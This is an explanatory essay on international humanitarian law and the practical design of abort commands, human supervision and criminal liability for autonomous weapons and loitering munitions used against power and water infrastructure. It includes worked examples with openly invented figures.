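Whatever the law requires, an operator needs a live sensor feed and an abort command that works during the weapon's final approach. The feed should show the target the weapon has chosen as well as the camera's view. The weapon must reject false abort commands from the enemy. It also needs somewhere safe to go after a genuine one, so that a drone diverted from a substation doesn't hit the houses next door.

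Limits on area and time work without a data link. They are especially useful for protecting infrastructure because dams and power stations don't move. Before launch, planners can load a map of places the weapon must not attack, including nuclear power stations and the substations that supply hospitals. The map helps only if the weapon can determine its own position, so interference with satellite navigation can defeat it. A time limit prevents the weapon from striking based on an outdated assessment.

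Self-destruction and self-neutralisation limit what a weapon can do after the useful part of its mission. A self-destruct mechanism blows the weapon up, while self-neutralisation makes it unable to explode. But a timer cannot detect that a bus has arrived, and a sensor may not recognise the bus, so the ICRC holds that such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

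McFarland treats the problem as one of managing risk. The operator of an ordinary weapon has to use it correctly, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous one has to watch for developments that make an unlawful strike too likely. The software may encounter a situation its designers did not anticipate, or there may be a "runaway failure", in which the weapon keeps malfunctioning and nobody can intervene. An abort command that runs through the faulty software may fail when the operator most needs it, which is a reason to build the command separately from the weapon's other software.

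### When the link fails

The enemy has good reason to jam the link between a drone and its operator near a valuable target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, since a drone often flies low at the end of its attack. Designers must therefore decide in advance what the drone will do if it loses contact with its operator.

| Response to a lost link | What happens if a bus is beside the substation | Main drawback |
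|---|---|---|
| Continue to the target | The drone strikes unless its own sensors make it break off | Nobody can stop it |
| Circle or return | The strike does not go ahead while the link is down | The enemy can protect the target with a jammer, and the drone may run out of power |
| Self-neutralise | The strike does not go ahead | The attacker loses the drone, and the wreckage may fall on people |

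When a drone loses its link, returning or circling is usually best for civilians, if it can do so safely. But if an army always programs its drones to turn back, the enemy can easily defend itself by jamming them. This pushes armies towards making the final approach autonomous. The operator chooses the target while the link works, and the drone then uses its camera to follow that target through the jamming. Such a drone hits more targets, but the operator cannot stop it once the signal is lost.

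How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies without a link. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive at the substation at random, on average once an hour. If *λ* is the rate of arrival and *t* is the time without a link, the chance that at least one arrives in that time is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses contact one kilometre from its target, it has about 33 seconds left to fly, and the chance of a new arrival in that time is about 1%. If it loses contact and searches for half an hour, the chance is about 39%. These figures are invented, but they show why a short final approach to a target chosen by a human is very different from a long unsupervised search.

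The formula counts only events that begin after the signal fails. It leaves out a danger that already existed but that the operator had not yet noticed, such as a hospital without backup power. News of that danger would never reach a drone cut off from its operator.

Enemy jamming does not release the attacker from its duties. Schmitt and Thurnher write that commanders who expect communications to fail should recognise that launch is probably their last chance to exercise judgement. They should therefore do more checks beforehand, and use the drone only if those checks will remain valid until contact resumes. If the link fails unexpectedly, that may excuse the operator, but the commander would still have to explain the choice of the drone's default behaviour.

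### The American directive

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must end the attack or get further instructions from the operator. Controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

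The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators intervene and end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. It does not require every autonomous weapon to meet this definition. It also does not specify how much damage is unacceptable, and an attack on a power station can cause most of its harm after a single explosion.

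The 2023 text kept the earlier rule that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms may not choose new targets if they lose communications. They may continue to a target that an operator has already chosen, which is the first option in the table.

These clauses may already be out of date. The June 2026 memorandum ordered an update to the directive and, according to CSIS, an annual review of it. The memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted in a U.S. Senate press release on Gallego's letter. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and in early December it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a new text. By then the department was planning a larger organisation for such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on deadlines for a command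 that defence secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

The United States also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and states that the speed of future warfare "may require" fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future.

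### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law imposes the same duty on other states. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

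Article 36 does not itself require an abort command. It requires reviewers to apply the other rules, so whether they insist on one depends on which side they take in the dispute about human control. A reviewer who follows Jensen could approve a weapon that reliably cancels its own unlawful attacks. A reviewer who follows the ICRC would ask whether a person can cancel those attacks and, if not, whether the weapon neutralises itself.

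Reviewers consider the normal or expected use of a weapon. If its users expect to fight in heavy jamming, testing the abort button on a range without jamming proves little. Reviewers need to know how often the abort command gets through, how long it takes and what the weapon does when the command fails. They can then approve the weapon for some uses and forbid others, such as attacks on power stations without a working communications link.

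The ICRC stresses that reviewers must be able to understand and predict how the weapon works. If a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, the state must review it again. This is hard to do for software that armies update every few weeks, and harder for software that keeps learning after activation. Jensen also relies on these reviews to keep unlawful weapons out of service, but acknowledges that states do not always carry them out strictly. The ICRC considers the reviews essential, but no substitute for agreed international limits.

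### Malware in a power network

Autonomous malware raises the same problem. It can spread through a network, search for a particular machine and disrupt it without further instructions. The rules on precautions apply if using the malware amounts to an attack, which it does if the attackers expect it to injure people or damage equipment. Lawyers disagree about whether using malware that only switches equipment off is an attack.

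Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of malware that damaged industrial equipment. It spread through the network at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and changed the settings of the centrifuges. It checked for particular Siemens control software before acting, and its makers gave it an expiry date of 24 June 2012. The software check corresponds to an autonomous weapon's target profile, and the expiry date corresponds to its time limit. Stuxnet was not used in a recognised armed conflict, and in 2020 Jensen found no public record of a fully autonomous cyber tool being used in such a conflict.

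Malware aimed at a power grid could be harder to contain. The same type of controller may run a military base's electricity supply and a hospital's, so identifying the controller type would not show which one the malware had reached. If the malware copies itself, the attackers would have to stop every copy. They might be unable to reach copies on isolated networks, and an abort command could reveal the operation to the defenders.

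Jensen also applies his rule on cancelling attacks to cyber weapons. He cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations by a group of experts that included him. In the manual's example, the attackers have mapped a network and are waiting for approval while an operator monitors the network. The operator must report any significant change as soon as possible. This duty protects a hospital that joins the network before launch. If the hospital joins afterwards and the attackers cannot reach the malware, its protection depends on whether the programmers made the malware check what each controller supplies before shutting that controller down.

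## What must operators and their commanders do in practice?

An abort command protects civilians only if someone is watching for reasons to send it and has the authority to do so. Armed forces assign that task and authority before an attack, in doctrine (their official guidance on how to fight), in the rules of engagement for each operation and in orders for each strike. No treaty lays out the whole procedure. Some of the steps below are legal requirements, some are policies that a state can change, and the rest are inferences about what the law would require of a careful armed force.

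| Stage | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Find out what the installation supplies | Law, as part of verifying the target and foreseeing harm |
| Before launch | Check the no-strike and restricted-target lists | Policy |
| Before launch | Estimate the civilian harm | Law, though the method is policy |
| Before launch | Limit the weapon's area and time | Law in the ICRC's view, and US policy |
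| Before launch | Write down which facts must stop the attack | Inference |
| In flight | Assign someone to watch and pass on news | Inference from the duty of constant care |
| In flight | Confirm the target | Law, with disagreement about when |
| In flight | Stop the attack if it appears unlawful | Law, though doing so without permission is inference |
| Afterwards | Hold other strikes with the same fault | Law |
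| Afterwards | Assess the damage, keep records and report | Mostly policy |

### Maps and lists

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), staff should work out the direct and indirect effects they can reasonably foresee from a strike. For a substation, that means knowing which lines leave it, which hospitals and pumps depend on them, how long their backup power lasts and how quickly engineers could repair the damage. This takes time and specialist advice, so the doctrine prioritises preparation before a crisis begins. Sari distinguishes NATO's "deliberate" targeting, which plans attacks on known targets, from "dynamic" targeting, which handles targets that emerge during operations. Substations don't move, so staff can usually study them through the slower, deliberate process.

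Staff then check the target against two lists. A no-strike list names objects that forces may not attack. A restricted-target list names lawful targets that they may attack only under certain conditions, such as with a particular weapon or a senior officer's approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American lists, but a newer edition replaced it in 2018, so some details may have changed.

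The 2015 instruction's most sensitive category includes hospitals, nuclear power stations, and dams whose destruction would flood civilian areas. Its second category includes substations, power lines and pumping stations that serve civilians. Every no-strike list must start from a core set of object types, which includes hospitals and water supply but not ordinary electricity. A planner who checked only the core set could find a hospital and a pumping station but miss the substation that powers both.

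No-strike lists do not determine which attacks are lawful. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, Germany pointed out that an object may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking it does not always break the law. Attacking an object that is not on the list may still be unlawful, because the object may be civilian.

Allies also disagree about listed objects that serve both military and civilian purposes. The 2021 NATO doctrine allows an attack on such an object only when its protected function has ended, so a hospital that houses a command post but still treats patients keeps its protection. The United States rejected this wording, arguing that an enemy could then shield a military objective by placing it inside a working civilian building. If a substation were on the list, the doctrine would seem to protect it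 as long as it served a hospital, whereas under the American view it could be a lawful target, subject to proportionality.

Lists also go out of date, and under the American rules an object could more easily stay a target than regain protection. Once an object had lost its protection, the Joint Chiefs of Staff only recommended periodic reviews. If it showed no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, staff were to work towards deleting its protected entry from the database. A substation that the enemy had stopped using could therefore remain an approved target until someone noticed the change. The Joint Chiefs' instruction does require a check against the latest list before an attack. Repeating that check just before the final dive would make sense for a munition that can circle for hours.

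### What the damage estimate leaves out

The American method of estimating civilian harm has five levels. Analysts first draw a zone around the target, based on how far the weapon's effects could reach. If no protected object lies inside the zone, they rate the risk as low and the attack may go ahead under the conditions for that level. Otherwise they move to the next level, which usually means tighter limits on the weapon or its fuze. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties.

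In 2015 the rules of engagement could also set a cut-off for estimated casualties, above which the decision went to a higher authority. Defense Daily reports that US doctrine dropped the cut-off in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that commanders who have such a number must discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes. A cut-off would do little to protect a hospital on the grid if the estimate did not count deaths from a blackout.

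That danger is real because analysts work outwards from the explosion, and a hospital 15 kilometres away lies far outside any zone they would draw around a drone's warhead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do provide for some wider effects, with specialists to estimate deaths from a broken dam or the spread of toxic chemicals. For cyber operations, they warn that damage can cascade through networks that soldiers and civilians share, and that the number of links between two systems may matter more than the distance between them, even if it is a thousand miles. Damage can spread through an electricity grid in the same way, whether malware or a drone disables it.

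The method also excludes passing cars, pedestrians whose presence analysts cannot predict, weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, so the operator has to watch for these during the flight. The instruction calls the estimates "perishable" and says that the images behind them should normally be no more than 90 days old. Images that old may be recent enough to show where the buildings are, but they can't show whether a hospital has fuel today. An estimate for infrastructure therefore needs its own expiry time, set by whichever fact is likely to change first.

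Both French and American doctrine treat these estimates as aids to judgement. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as decision support, not a restrictive framework. The American instruction says that the method should not be the "sole justification" for delaying fire on a lawful target. But the instruction expressly leaves legal obligations unchanged, and an operator who stops a strike because the expected harm is excessive is applying the proportionality rule.

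### Writing abort criteria

An operator with two minutes left cannot weigh a city's water supply against an air campaign from scratch. The commander should do most of that weighing before launch and give the operator instructions based on facts the operator can recognise. An instruction should be something like "Stop if the hospital's generators fail" rather than "Stop if the harm becomes excessive", which repeats the law and leaves the operator to do all the weighing.

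The criteria for stopping an attack on a substation might include the military customer disconnecting from the grid, backup power failing at a hospital, people entering the blast area, or the target not being confirmed by a set time. The operator also needs the authority to stop for unlisted reasons, since no list can cover everything.

### Who watches and who can stop the attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that weapon operators, commanders and analysts have an "inherent responsibility" to identify civilian objects near a target before attacking it. An operator can identify a bus beside the target's fence without help, but needs an analyst to learn about a distant hospital. The analyst must follow reports about the power grid, know which weapons are in the air and be able to speak to the operator directly.

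States differ on whether someone must always identify a planned target again at the mission stage. Under Italy's reservation to the 2016 NATO doctrine, identification during mission planning and execution is a standing requirement only for dynamic targeting. A second look at a fixed substation may add little to the identification of the building, but someone still has to check whether the enemy is using it.

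The operator should be able to abort without asking anyone. NATO's doctrine favours delegating control of targeting "as low as is reasonably possible", though it doesn't refer specifically to aborts. The stronger reason is that an unnecessary abort usually means the attacker has to come back later, whereas nobody can undo an unlawful strike. Permission to launch can therefore stay with a senior commander, while the operator, the analyst's supervisor and the commander can each stop the attack. Only the person who authorised the attack, or someone more senior, should be able to restart it.

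An abort can endanger the attacker's own side. If aircraft are about to fly past an air-defence site on the assumption that it has lost power, stopping the strike could get their crews killed. Those aircraft should therefore be alerted at the same time as the abort, so that they can turn back. The risk to them does not make an unlawful strike lawful, and an order never to abort would raise questions of criminal responsibility for everyone involved.

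### How many weapons can one operator supervise?

There is no single safe number, because it depends on how long each decision takes. Take again the operator who checks each drone's video for 5 seconds in turn, with 5 seconds of equipment delay and a 90-second abort window. If *N* is the number of drones and *d* is the time needed for a decision, the operator can be sure of stopping any one of them only if

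5(*N* − 1) + 5 + *d* ≤ 90

In a hypothetical example, one operator can supervise 16 drones if a decision about a bus takes 10 seconds, but only six if a decision about a hospital's power supply takes 60 seconds. The example assumes that only one drone has a problem and that the operator notices it at once.

Commanders should set the limit on how many weapons one operator supervises by testing their own crews under difficult conditions, with several alarms and a poor communications link, rather than by how many video feeds fit on a screen. They can raise the limit by staggering strikes, adding analysts or providing one command that suspends a whole group of weapons.

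### Training operators to stop

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts who estimate civilian harm to be qualified and certified, and to understand the rules of engagement where they serve. The people who act on those estimates also need practice. In the ICRC's view, users of an autonomous weapon must understand its sensors and target profile, including how darkness, weather and enemy deception might affect them.

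Good exercises would include late messages, false reports, lost links, and long, uneventful flights in which the reason to abort comes without warning. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to fire early and trust the system, so an army that rewards only successful strikes should expect its operators to hesitate to abort. Commanders should also take part, because they must write the abort criteria and accept the result when an operator applies them. An operator who stops a lawful strike in good faith should not be punished, but the information behind the decision should be reviewed.

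### When the information is doubtful

The 2021 NATO doctrine includes a presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States did not accept this presumption that year, arguing that customary law does not contain it and that it might require more certainty than combat allows.

Operators can often avoid this dispute by delaying the attack. If the weapon can circle safely, the operator should suspend the attack while an analyst checks the report. If it cannot, the commander should already have decided how reliable a source must be to trigger an abort. The American procedure for the no-strike list offers a model. Commanders may add an object before anyone has verified it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "prudent" if the object is at risk. For a weapon in flight, the same approach would mean acting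 on a credible report before verifying it.

An enemy could exploit this by sending false reports of failed generators. The operator's unit therefore needs a quick way to authenticate the sender, even if it cannot immediately confirm the report. A time limit on each suspension prevents a single unconfirmed report from protecting a target indefinitely.

### After the attack

If the first munition has hit the wrong target, or the operator has stopped it because of faulty intelligence, other weapons may be on their way because of the same error. The duty to cancel or suspend applies to any that can still turn back. The operator should report the fault at once, and the commander should hold any strike that relied on the same information.

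The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a collateral damage assessment as a judgement, made after the attack, of the amount and effects of the civilian harm. After an attack on a power station, staff would have to find out over the following days whether hospitals had electricity and taps had water, because a picture of the crater taken the same afternoon would not show this. They would then have to compare the findings with their estimate, so that they do not repeat any error when they assess the next substation.

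The unit should record what information it had, when it arrived, who saw it, whether the link was working and why the operator did or did not intervene. American commands already had to log the time of each change to the no-strike list and the reason for it. The list also needs updating after an abort, because another operator may receive the same target the next day. According to the American instruction, delay in passing on changes increases the risk of unintended damage.

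### A worked example: the substation

The numbers in this example are invented. A commander sends a loitering munition against a substation that powers an enemy air-defence site. The substation also supplies a hospital and a pumping station that serves 40,000 people. Engineers would need 36 hours to repair the substation.

At launch, planners believe the strike has a 90% chance of shutting down the air-defence site for 6 hours, which would let friendly aircraft fly past. The expected shutdown is therefore 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 hours. The hospital's generator has a 10% chance of failing, which would kill ten patients, so the planners expect one death there on average. They expect one more death from the lack of clean water. The commander judges that two deaths would not be excessive, though another commander might disagree. One of the written abort criteria is that the air-defence site has disconnected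 from the grid.

During the flight, an analyst sees from a thermal image and a monitored power line that the site has switched to its own generators. The strike would now shut the site down only if those generators also failed, and the analyst estimates a 5% chance of that.

| | At launch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutting down the site | 90% | 5% |
| Expected shutdown | 5.4 hours | 0.3 hours |
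| Expected civilian deaths | 2 | 2 |

The expected harm has not changed, but the strike has lost almost all its military value. If the site is unlikely to need the grid again, the substation is now a civilian object and the operator must stop. A lawyer might argue that the substation remains a military objective because the site could reconnect to it, but two expected deaths would still be very hard to justify for an average shutdown of 18 minutes. The operator doesn't have to settle the substation's status, because the decision is the same either way. The figures only illustrate the change, since the law doesn't specify how many deaths an hour of shutdown can justify.

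The munition flies at 30 metres per second and can turn away until it is 300 metres from the target, or 10 seconds before impact.

| Time to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 min 0 s | The analyst sees that the site has switched to generators |
| 4 min 0 s | The message reaches the operator |
| 3 min 55 s | The operator notices it |
| 3 min 25 s | The operator has compared it with the abort criteria |
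| 2 min 45 s | The analyst has confirmed it by voice, and the operator sends the command |
| 2 min 42 s | The munition turns away |
| 10 s | Last moment at which it could have turned |

The analyst and operator used 198 seconds of the 350-second abort window. If the operator had needed permission from a commander who took three minutes to answer, the permission would have come 15 seconds after the explosion.

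The munition has enough power to circle for 20 minutes, so the operator suspends the attack and sends it to wait over an empty field. The operator also warns the aircraft that the site is still working. If the site has not reconnected to the grid when the battery runs low, the operator cancels the attack and flies the munition to a safe disposal area.

**The link fails.** If the connection drops 5 minutes before impact, a minute before the message would have arrived, the munition will either circle or continue the strike, depending on how the commander programmed it. The operator should still report the problem immediately, because someone may be able to restore the link through another aircraft or warn the hospital to start its generator. If planners knew that the site had its own generators, they could have foreseen the switch and should have been wary of letting the munition continue without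 a link.

**The information is uncertain.** Now suppose the report comes from a single source and the analyst thinks it is 60% likely to be true. The expected shutdown is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 2.34 hours, less than half the original figure. That average is relevant to proportionality, but it cannot establish whether the substation is a military objective. If the switch to generators would make the substation civilian, it is now probably civilian, so the attack would fail Norway's test for doubtful targets. Other states' tests are less clear. The munition can circle for 20 minutes and the analyst needs only five to check the report, so the operator should suspend the attack. The case for continuing would be stronger if the munition could not wait and delay would endanger aircrew who could not turn back, but the commander should have planned for that before launch.

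**The operator can veto the strike but cannot see the target.** Without video, the operator can still act on the analyst's message but would miss a bus at the fence. The commander should assign someone else to watch the substation, perhaps through another drone, and tell the operator to abort unless that person confirms the target and its surroundings at least two minutes before impact. The weapon would still strike unless the operator aborted, but the procedure would make the strike depend on a human's approval.

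## Is an operator who fails to stop an attack guilty of a war crime?

Suppose the operator in the substation example reads the analyst's message, realises that the air-defence site no longer needs the grid, and lets the munition strike anyway. This breaches the duty to cancel or suspend the attack, but it is not in itself a war crime, because neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, makes it a crime to neglect precautions in attack. A prosecutor would have to prove one of the crimes of unlawful attack instead. The treaties define those crimes by what a person does, such as "directing" or "launching" an attack, and this operator only watched. Legal researcher Marta Bo describes both obstacles in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

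### What a prosecutor could charge

For wars between states, the most relevant crimes are in Article 8(2)(b) of the Rome Statute. Point (i) covers intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and point (ii) covers intentionally directing one against civilian objects. A strike on a substation that serves only a hospital would come under point (ii). The prosecutor would not have to prove that anybody died, because the crime consists of directing the attack.

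If the substation also powers a military base, it may be a lawful target, and the prosecutor would have to rely on point (iv), which covers launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The word "clearly" protects people who made a debatable judgement. "Overall" means that the accused can count advantages far from the target, but only those they could foresee at the time. The ICC's Elements of Crimes also requires prosecutors to prove that the accused judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. The court evaluates that judgement using the information the accused had, so an operator probably could not avoid conviction by claiming to have thought the patients' lives unimportant.

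For power and water, the word "will" may matter even more. The proportionality rule includes harm that is only possible. If a blackout has a 10% chance of killing 100 patients, the expected loss is ten lives, which may be excessive and oblige the operator to stop. But the operator does not know that the attack will kill anyone, so letting it continue is probably not a crime under point (iv). If the hospital then reports that its generators have failed and that patients are on ventilators, that report can both trigger the duty to abort and give the operator the knowledge that the crime requires.

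Additional Protocol I has its own list of "grave breaches", the violations that states must treat as crimes. Under Article 85(3), an unlawful attack is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury. The article covers attacks on civilians, attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause excessive harm, and, in a separate entry, attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It has no general entry for attacks on civilian objects. Destroying a civilian substation without killing or seriously injuring anyone could therefore be a crime at the ICC but not a grave breach under Article 85(3).

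In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) points out that the Rome Statute's list of war crimes for civil wars omits both attacks on civilian objects and attacks that cause excessive harm. An operator who let a drone destroy a town's waterworks in a civil war could therefore face trial at the ICC only if the facts fitted some other crime.

The Rome Statute also punishes extensive destruction of property that military necessity does not justify, if the perpetrator acts unlawfully and wantonly. This crime comes from the 1949 Geneva Conventions and covers only property they protect. For ordinary civilian infrastructure, that mainly means property in occupied territory, so the crime would rarely cover a substation behind enemy lines. ICTY judges accepted that destroying a single hospital could be extensive enough, but destroying one transformer yard might not be. A related charge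 failed in the appeal over Mostar's Old Bridge because destroying the bridge offered a military advantage. A separate Rome Statute crime, destroying the enemy's property without imperative military necessity, requires neither occupation nor extensive damage, but a prosecutor would still have to overcome the argument that the destruction was militarily necessary.

### Whose act is the strike?

Gaeta argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs the act of attacking, even if the software picks the target or malfunctions. The same is true of any other weapon. If a shell goes astray and lands on a school, the gunner has still carried out an attack, and a court would then ask what the gunner knew and intended. A defence lawyer might argue that the operator of an autonomous weapon did not carry out the attack because the weapon selected its own target. Some scholars think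 a machine can perform a criminal act, because they count any physical movement as an act, whether or not anybody willed it. On the traditional view, an act expresses a person's will, so a machine cannot perform one. Gaeta considers the guilty machine a purely theoretical idea.

Gaeta also describes a 2019 crash near Los Angeles, in which a Tesla ran a red light and killed two people. The car was on Autopilot, but a court convicted the driver, who was still required to supervise it.

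This account applies easily to an operator who must approve each strike. Approval is an act, so no special theory is needed to find an operator guilty if they approve a strike on a substation they know is civilian.

An operator with only a veto is a harder case, because criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind at the time of the act. The operator may launch a drone lawfully and learn ten minutes later that its target supplies only a hospital. Gaeta notes that in the treaties, "directing" an attack seems to include every step in deciding on it, whereas "launching" or "making" an attack seems to mean only the actual use of violence. An operator who is still supervising the drone when the news arrives might therefore still be directing the attack, though Gaeta does not go that far. This argument would be less useful for attacks that cause excessive harm, because the Rome Statute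 uses "launching" for that crime. It also seems strained if a colleague launched the drone and the operator has only watched it fly.

### Bo's argument for guilt by omission

Bo relies instead on commission by omission, under which a person can commit a crime by failing to prevent a result they were able and legally obliged to prevent. The Asser Institute (2023), where Bo works, illustrates this with someone who watches another person drown despite being able to save them easily. A lifeguard would be a better example, because in many countries a passer-by has no legal duty to attempt a rescue. Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) examines whether this doctrine can apply to people who use autonomous weapons.

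Bo finds a duty to act in the rules on precautions, because lawyers have interpreted the duty to suspend an attack as binding the people who carry it out. She concedes that monitoring an attack may differ from executing it, but thinks the rule still supports an operator's liability. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she adds an idea from national criminal law, where a "guarantor" is someone with a legal duty to protect others or to control a source of danger. An autonomous weapon is a source of danger that its supervisor is there to control.

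Treaties bind states, which weakens the case for convicting an individual operator. According to Roth (2019), in *Improper Omission*, many scholars doubt that these treaties impose duties on individuals, and consider the rules too loosely worded to support a criminal conviction. International tribunals have nonetheless relied on them. Bo replies that national laws, military manuals and rules of engagement pass the duties on to particular people. Roth worries that relying on national rules could make international crimes differ from country to country, but accepts that courts sometimes need them to establish what a particular soldier had to do. An order to abort if a hospital's generators fail would therefore help a prosecutor establish the operator's duty.

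A person who is able to stop a crime may not have a legal duty to do so. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Erhard Milch, a German air force field marshal, over experiments on prisoners in the air force's control. The judges held that he had no specific obligation to stop the experiments, even if he had the power to, because his duties were limited to building and delivering aircraft. Roth thinks courts would probably now find this reasoning too formal. The same argument could still help an analyst who sat beside an abort button but had no role in the attack.

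An operator can be guilty by omission only if they were able to stop the weapon. This excludes someone whose data link failed or who learned of the danger too late to abort. Roth cites the old principle that nobody has to do the impossible, though he finds that courts have been reluctant to excuse inaction. The ICTY refused to accept a lack of resources as a justification where the law set absolute standards. But it partly acquitted Zlatko Aleksovski, a prison commander, reasoning that he could only have reported the detainees' conditions or resigned, and that neither would have helped them. An operator with a working abort command has a much more effective option.

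Bo says that commission by omission seems to be limited to crimes that require a particular result. It would therefore apply more readily under Additional Protocol I, which requires death or serious injury, than under the Rome Statute, which defines the main attack crimes by conduct. Roth disagrees with this limit and asks instead whether the failure to act is equivalent to committing the crime.

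Where a crime requires a result, a court has to decide what would have happened if the operator had acted. In the substation example, the operator had minutes to spare, so an abort would very probably have worked. If jamming had blocked half of all abort commands that day, the court could hardly be sure of that. If patients died after a blackout, the court would also have to establish that the loss of power killed them, rather than the illnesses that had put them in hospital.

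If a commander deliberately sends a drone to destroy a civilian waterworks, an operator who stays silent might be an accomplice. Roth reports that the ICTY required an accomplice's omission to have a substantial effect on the crime, but did not require proof that the crime would have failed if the accomplice had acted. The Rome Statute is stricter about the accomplice's state of mind, because it generally requires the accomplice to have the purpose of facilitating the crime.

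### How the treaties treat omissions

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Bo interprets this as treating omissions like acts for the Protocol's crimes. But the article addresses states, so an operator's liability still depends on how their own country has implemented it. Most national legal systems recognise commission by omission. German law has a general clause on omissions that also applies to international crimes. French law officially rejects the idea, though Roth notes that France's broad rules on negligence cover some of the same conduct. German and French operators who did nothing to stop the same attack could therefore face different charges at home.

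The Rome Statute has no general clause on omissions, although it nearly included one. In 1998 negotiators had a draft Article 28, with many words still in brackets, that would have made people liable for intentionally or knowingly failing to prevent the result of a crime. Unless the crime's definition already mentioned an omission, liability would also have required that the person had an existing duty "under this Statute" or had created the danger that led to the crime. The negotiators dropped the article, largely because France objected. France argued that this form of liability did not exist in its legal tradition, and that the clause would violate the principle that courts may punish only what the law has already made a crime.

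Scholars disagree about what the deletion means. Roth calls it a "missed opportunity" and finds nothing in the discussions to show that states meant to exclude liability for omissions. The Statute requires criminal "conduct", which can include doing nothing. Its rule of strict interpretation applies to the definitions of crimes, but arguably not to general principles about who is responsible for them. The ICTY and the Rwanda tribunal convicted people for omissions even though their statutes had no general clause on omissions.

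A defence lawyer could reply that those tribunals' founders had not considered and then removed such a clause. This argument has some force, and it is hard to predict how the ICC would rule on a purely passive operator. Even the draft clause would have left doubt about whether such an operator was guilty. The duty to cancel an attack comes from Additional Protocol I and customary law, so it is not obviously a duty "under this Statute". The words about creating a danger would fit an operator who had launched the drone better than one who took over its supervision in mid-flight.

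### What the operator knew

Suppose a drone is hunting for an army's mobile generators and locks on to a lorry taking a civilian repair crew to a damaged substation. A knowing operator recognises the crew and lets the drone strike. A reckless operator thinks the lorry may be carrying a repair crew and has time to check, but lets the drone strike anyway. An inattentive operator is not looking at the screen.

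The knowing operator has the required state of mind under both treaties, even without wanting the crew dead. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Bo likewise includes operators who are virtually certain that civilians will die.

The treaties differ in how they treat a reckless operator. Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to act "wilfully", which international judges have read to include recklessness. Gaeta cites the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the ICTY convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges seem to have required intent to attack but only recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians. The ICC's Elements of Crimes require intent or knowledge on both points. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader,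 the ICC refused to extend liability to people who only foresee and accept a risk, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). Bo notes that scholars still disagree about whether the Rome Statute must be read so narrowly.

The inattentive operator is probably not guilty under either treaty, because carelessness is not enough. But the ICTY wrote in the Galić case that it was enough if the attacker "should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. Taken literally, those words could cover an operator who never looked, but they fit better with one who ignored obvious signs or looked away because they feared what they would see.

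| Operator | State of mind under Additional Protocol I | State of mind under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the repair crew and lets the drone strike | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Suspects and carries on | Probably sufficient | Probably insufficient |
| Never looks | Probably insufficient | Insufficient |

The Protocol's lower standard is less useful to prosecutors when the target is a power station that serves both an army and a hospital. For attacks that cause excessive harm, the Protocol also requires "knowledge" that the harm will follow. An operator who suspects that the hospital's backup generators have failed, but doesn't ask, may therefore escape conviction under either treaty.

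A related gap is that neither treaty has a separate crime covering all indiscriminate attacks, which are attacks not aimed at a specific military objective. One example is an attack by a drone set to strike any substation it finds. The ICTY treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, and Bo reports that the ICC did the same in the trial of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader. Gaeta doubts that the Rome Statute allows this, because a person who risks civilians' lives does not necessarily intend to attack them.

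Whether an operator is reckless also depends on the target. SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, notes that attackers may be able to rely more on automated information when the target is a military base than when it is a bridge, whose status depends on how it is used. An operator who accepts a camera's match on a bridge without asking who uses it therefore takes a greater risk than one who accepts a match on a base.

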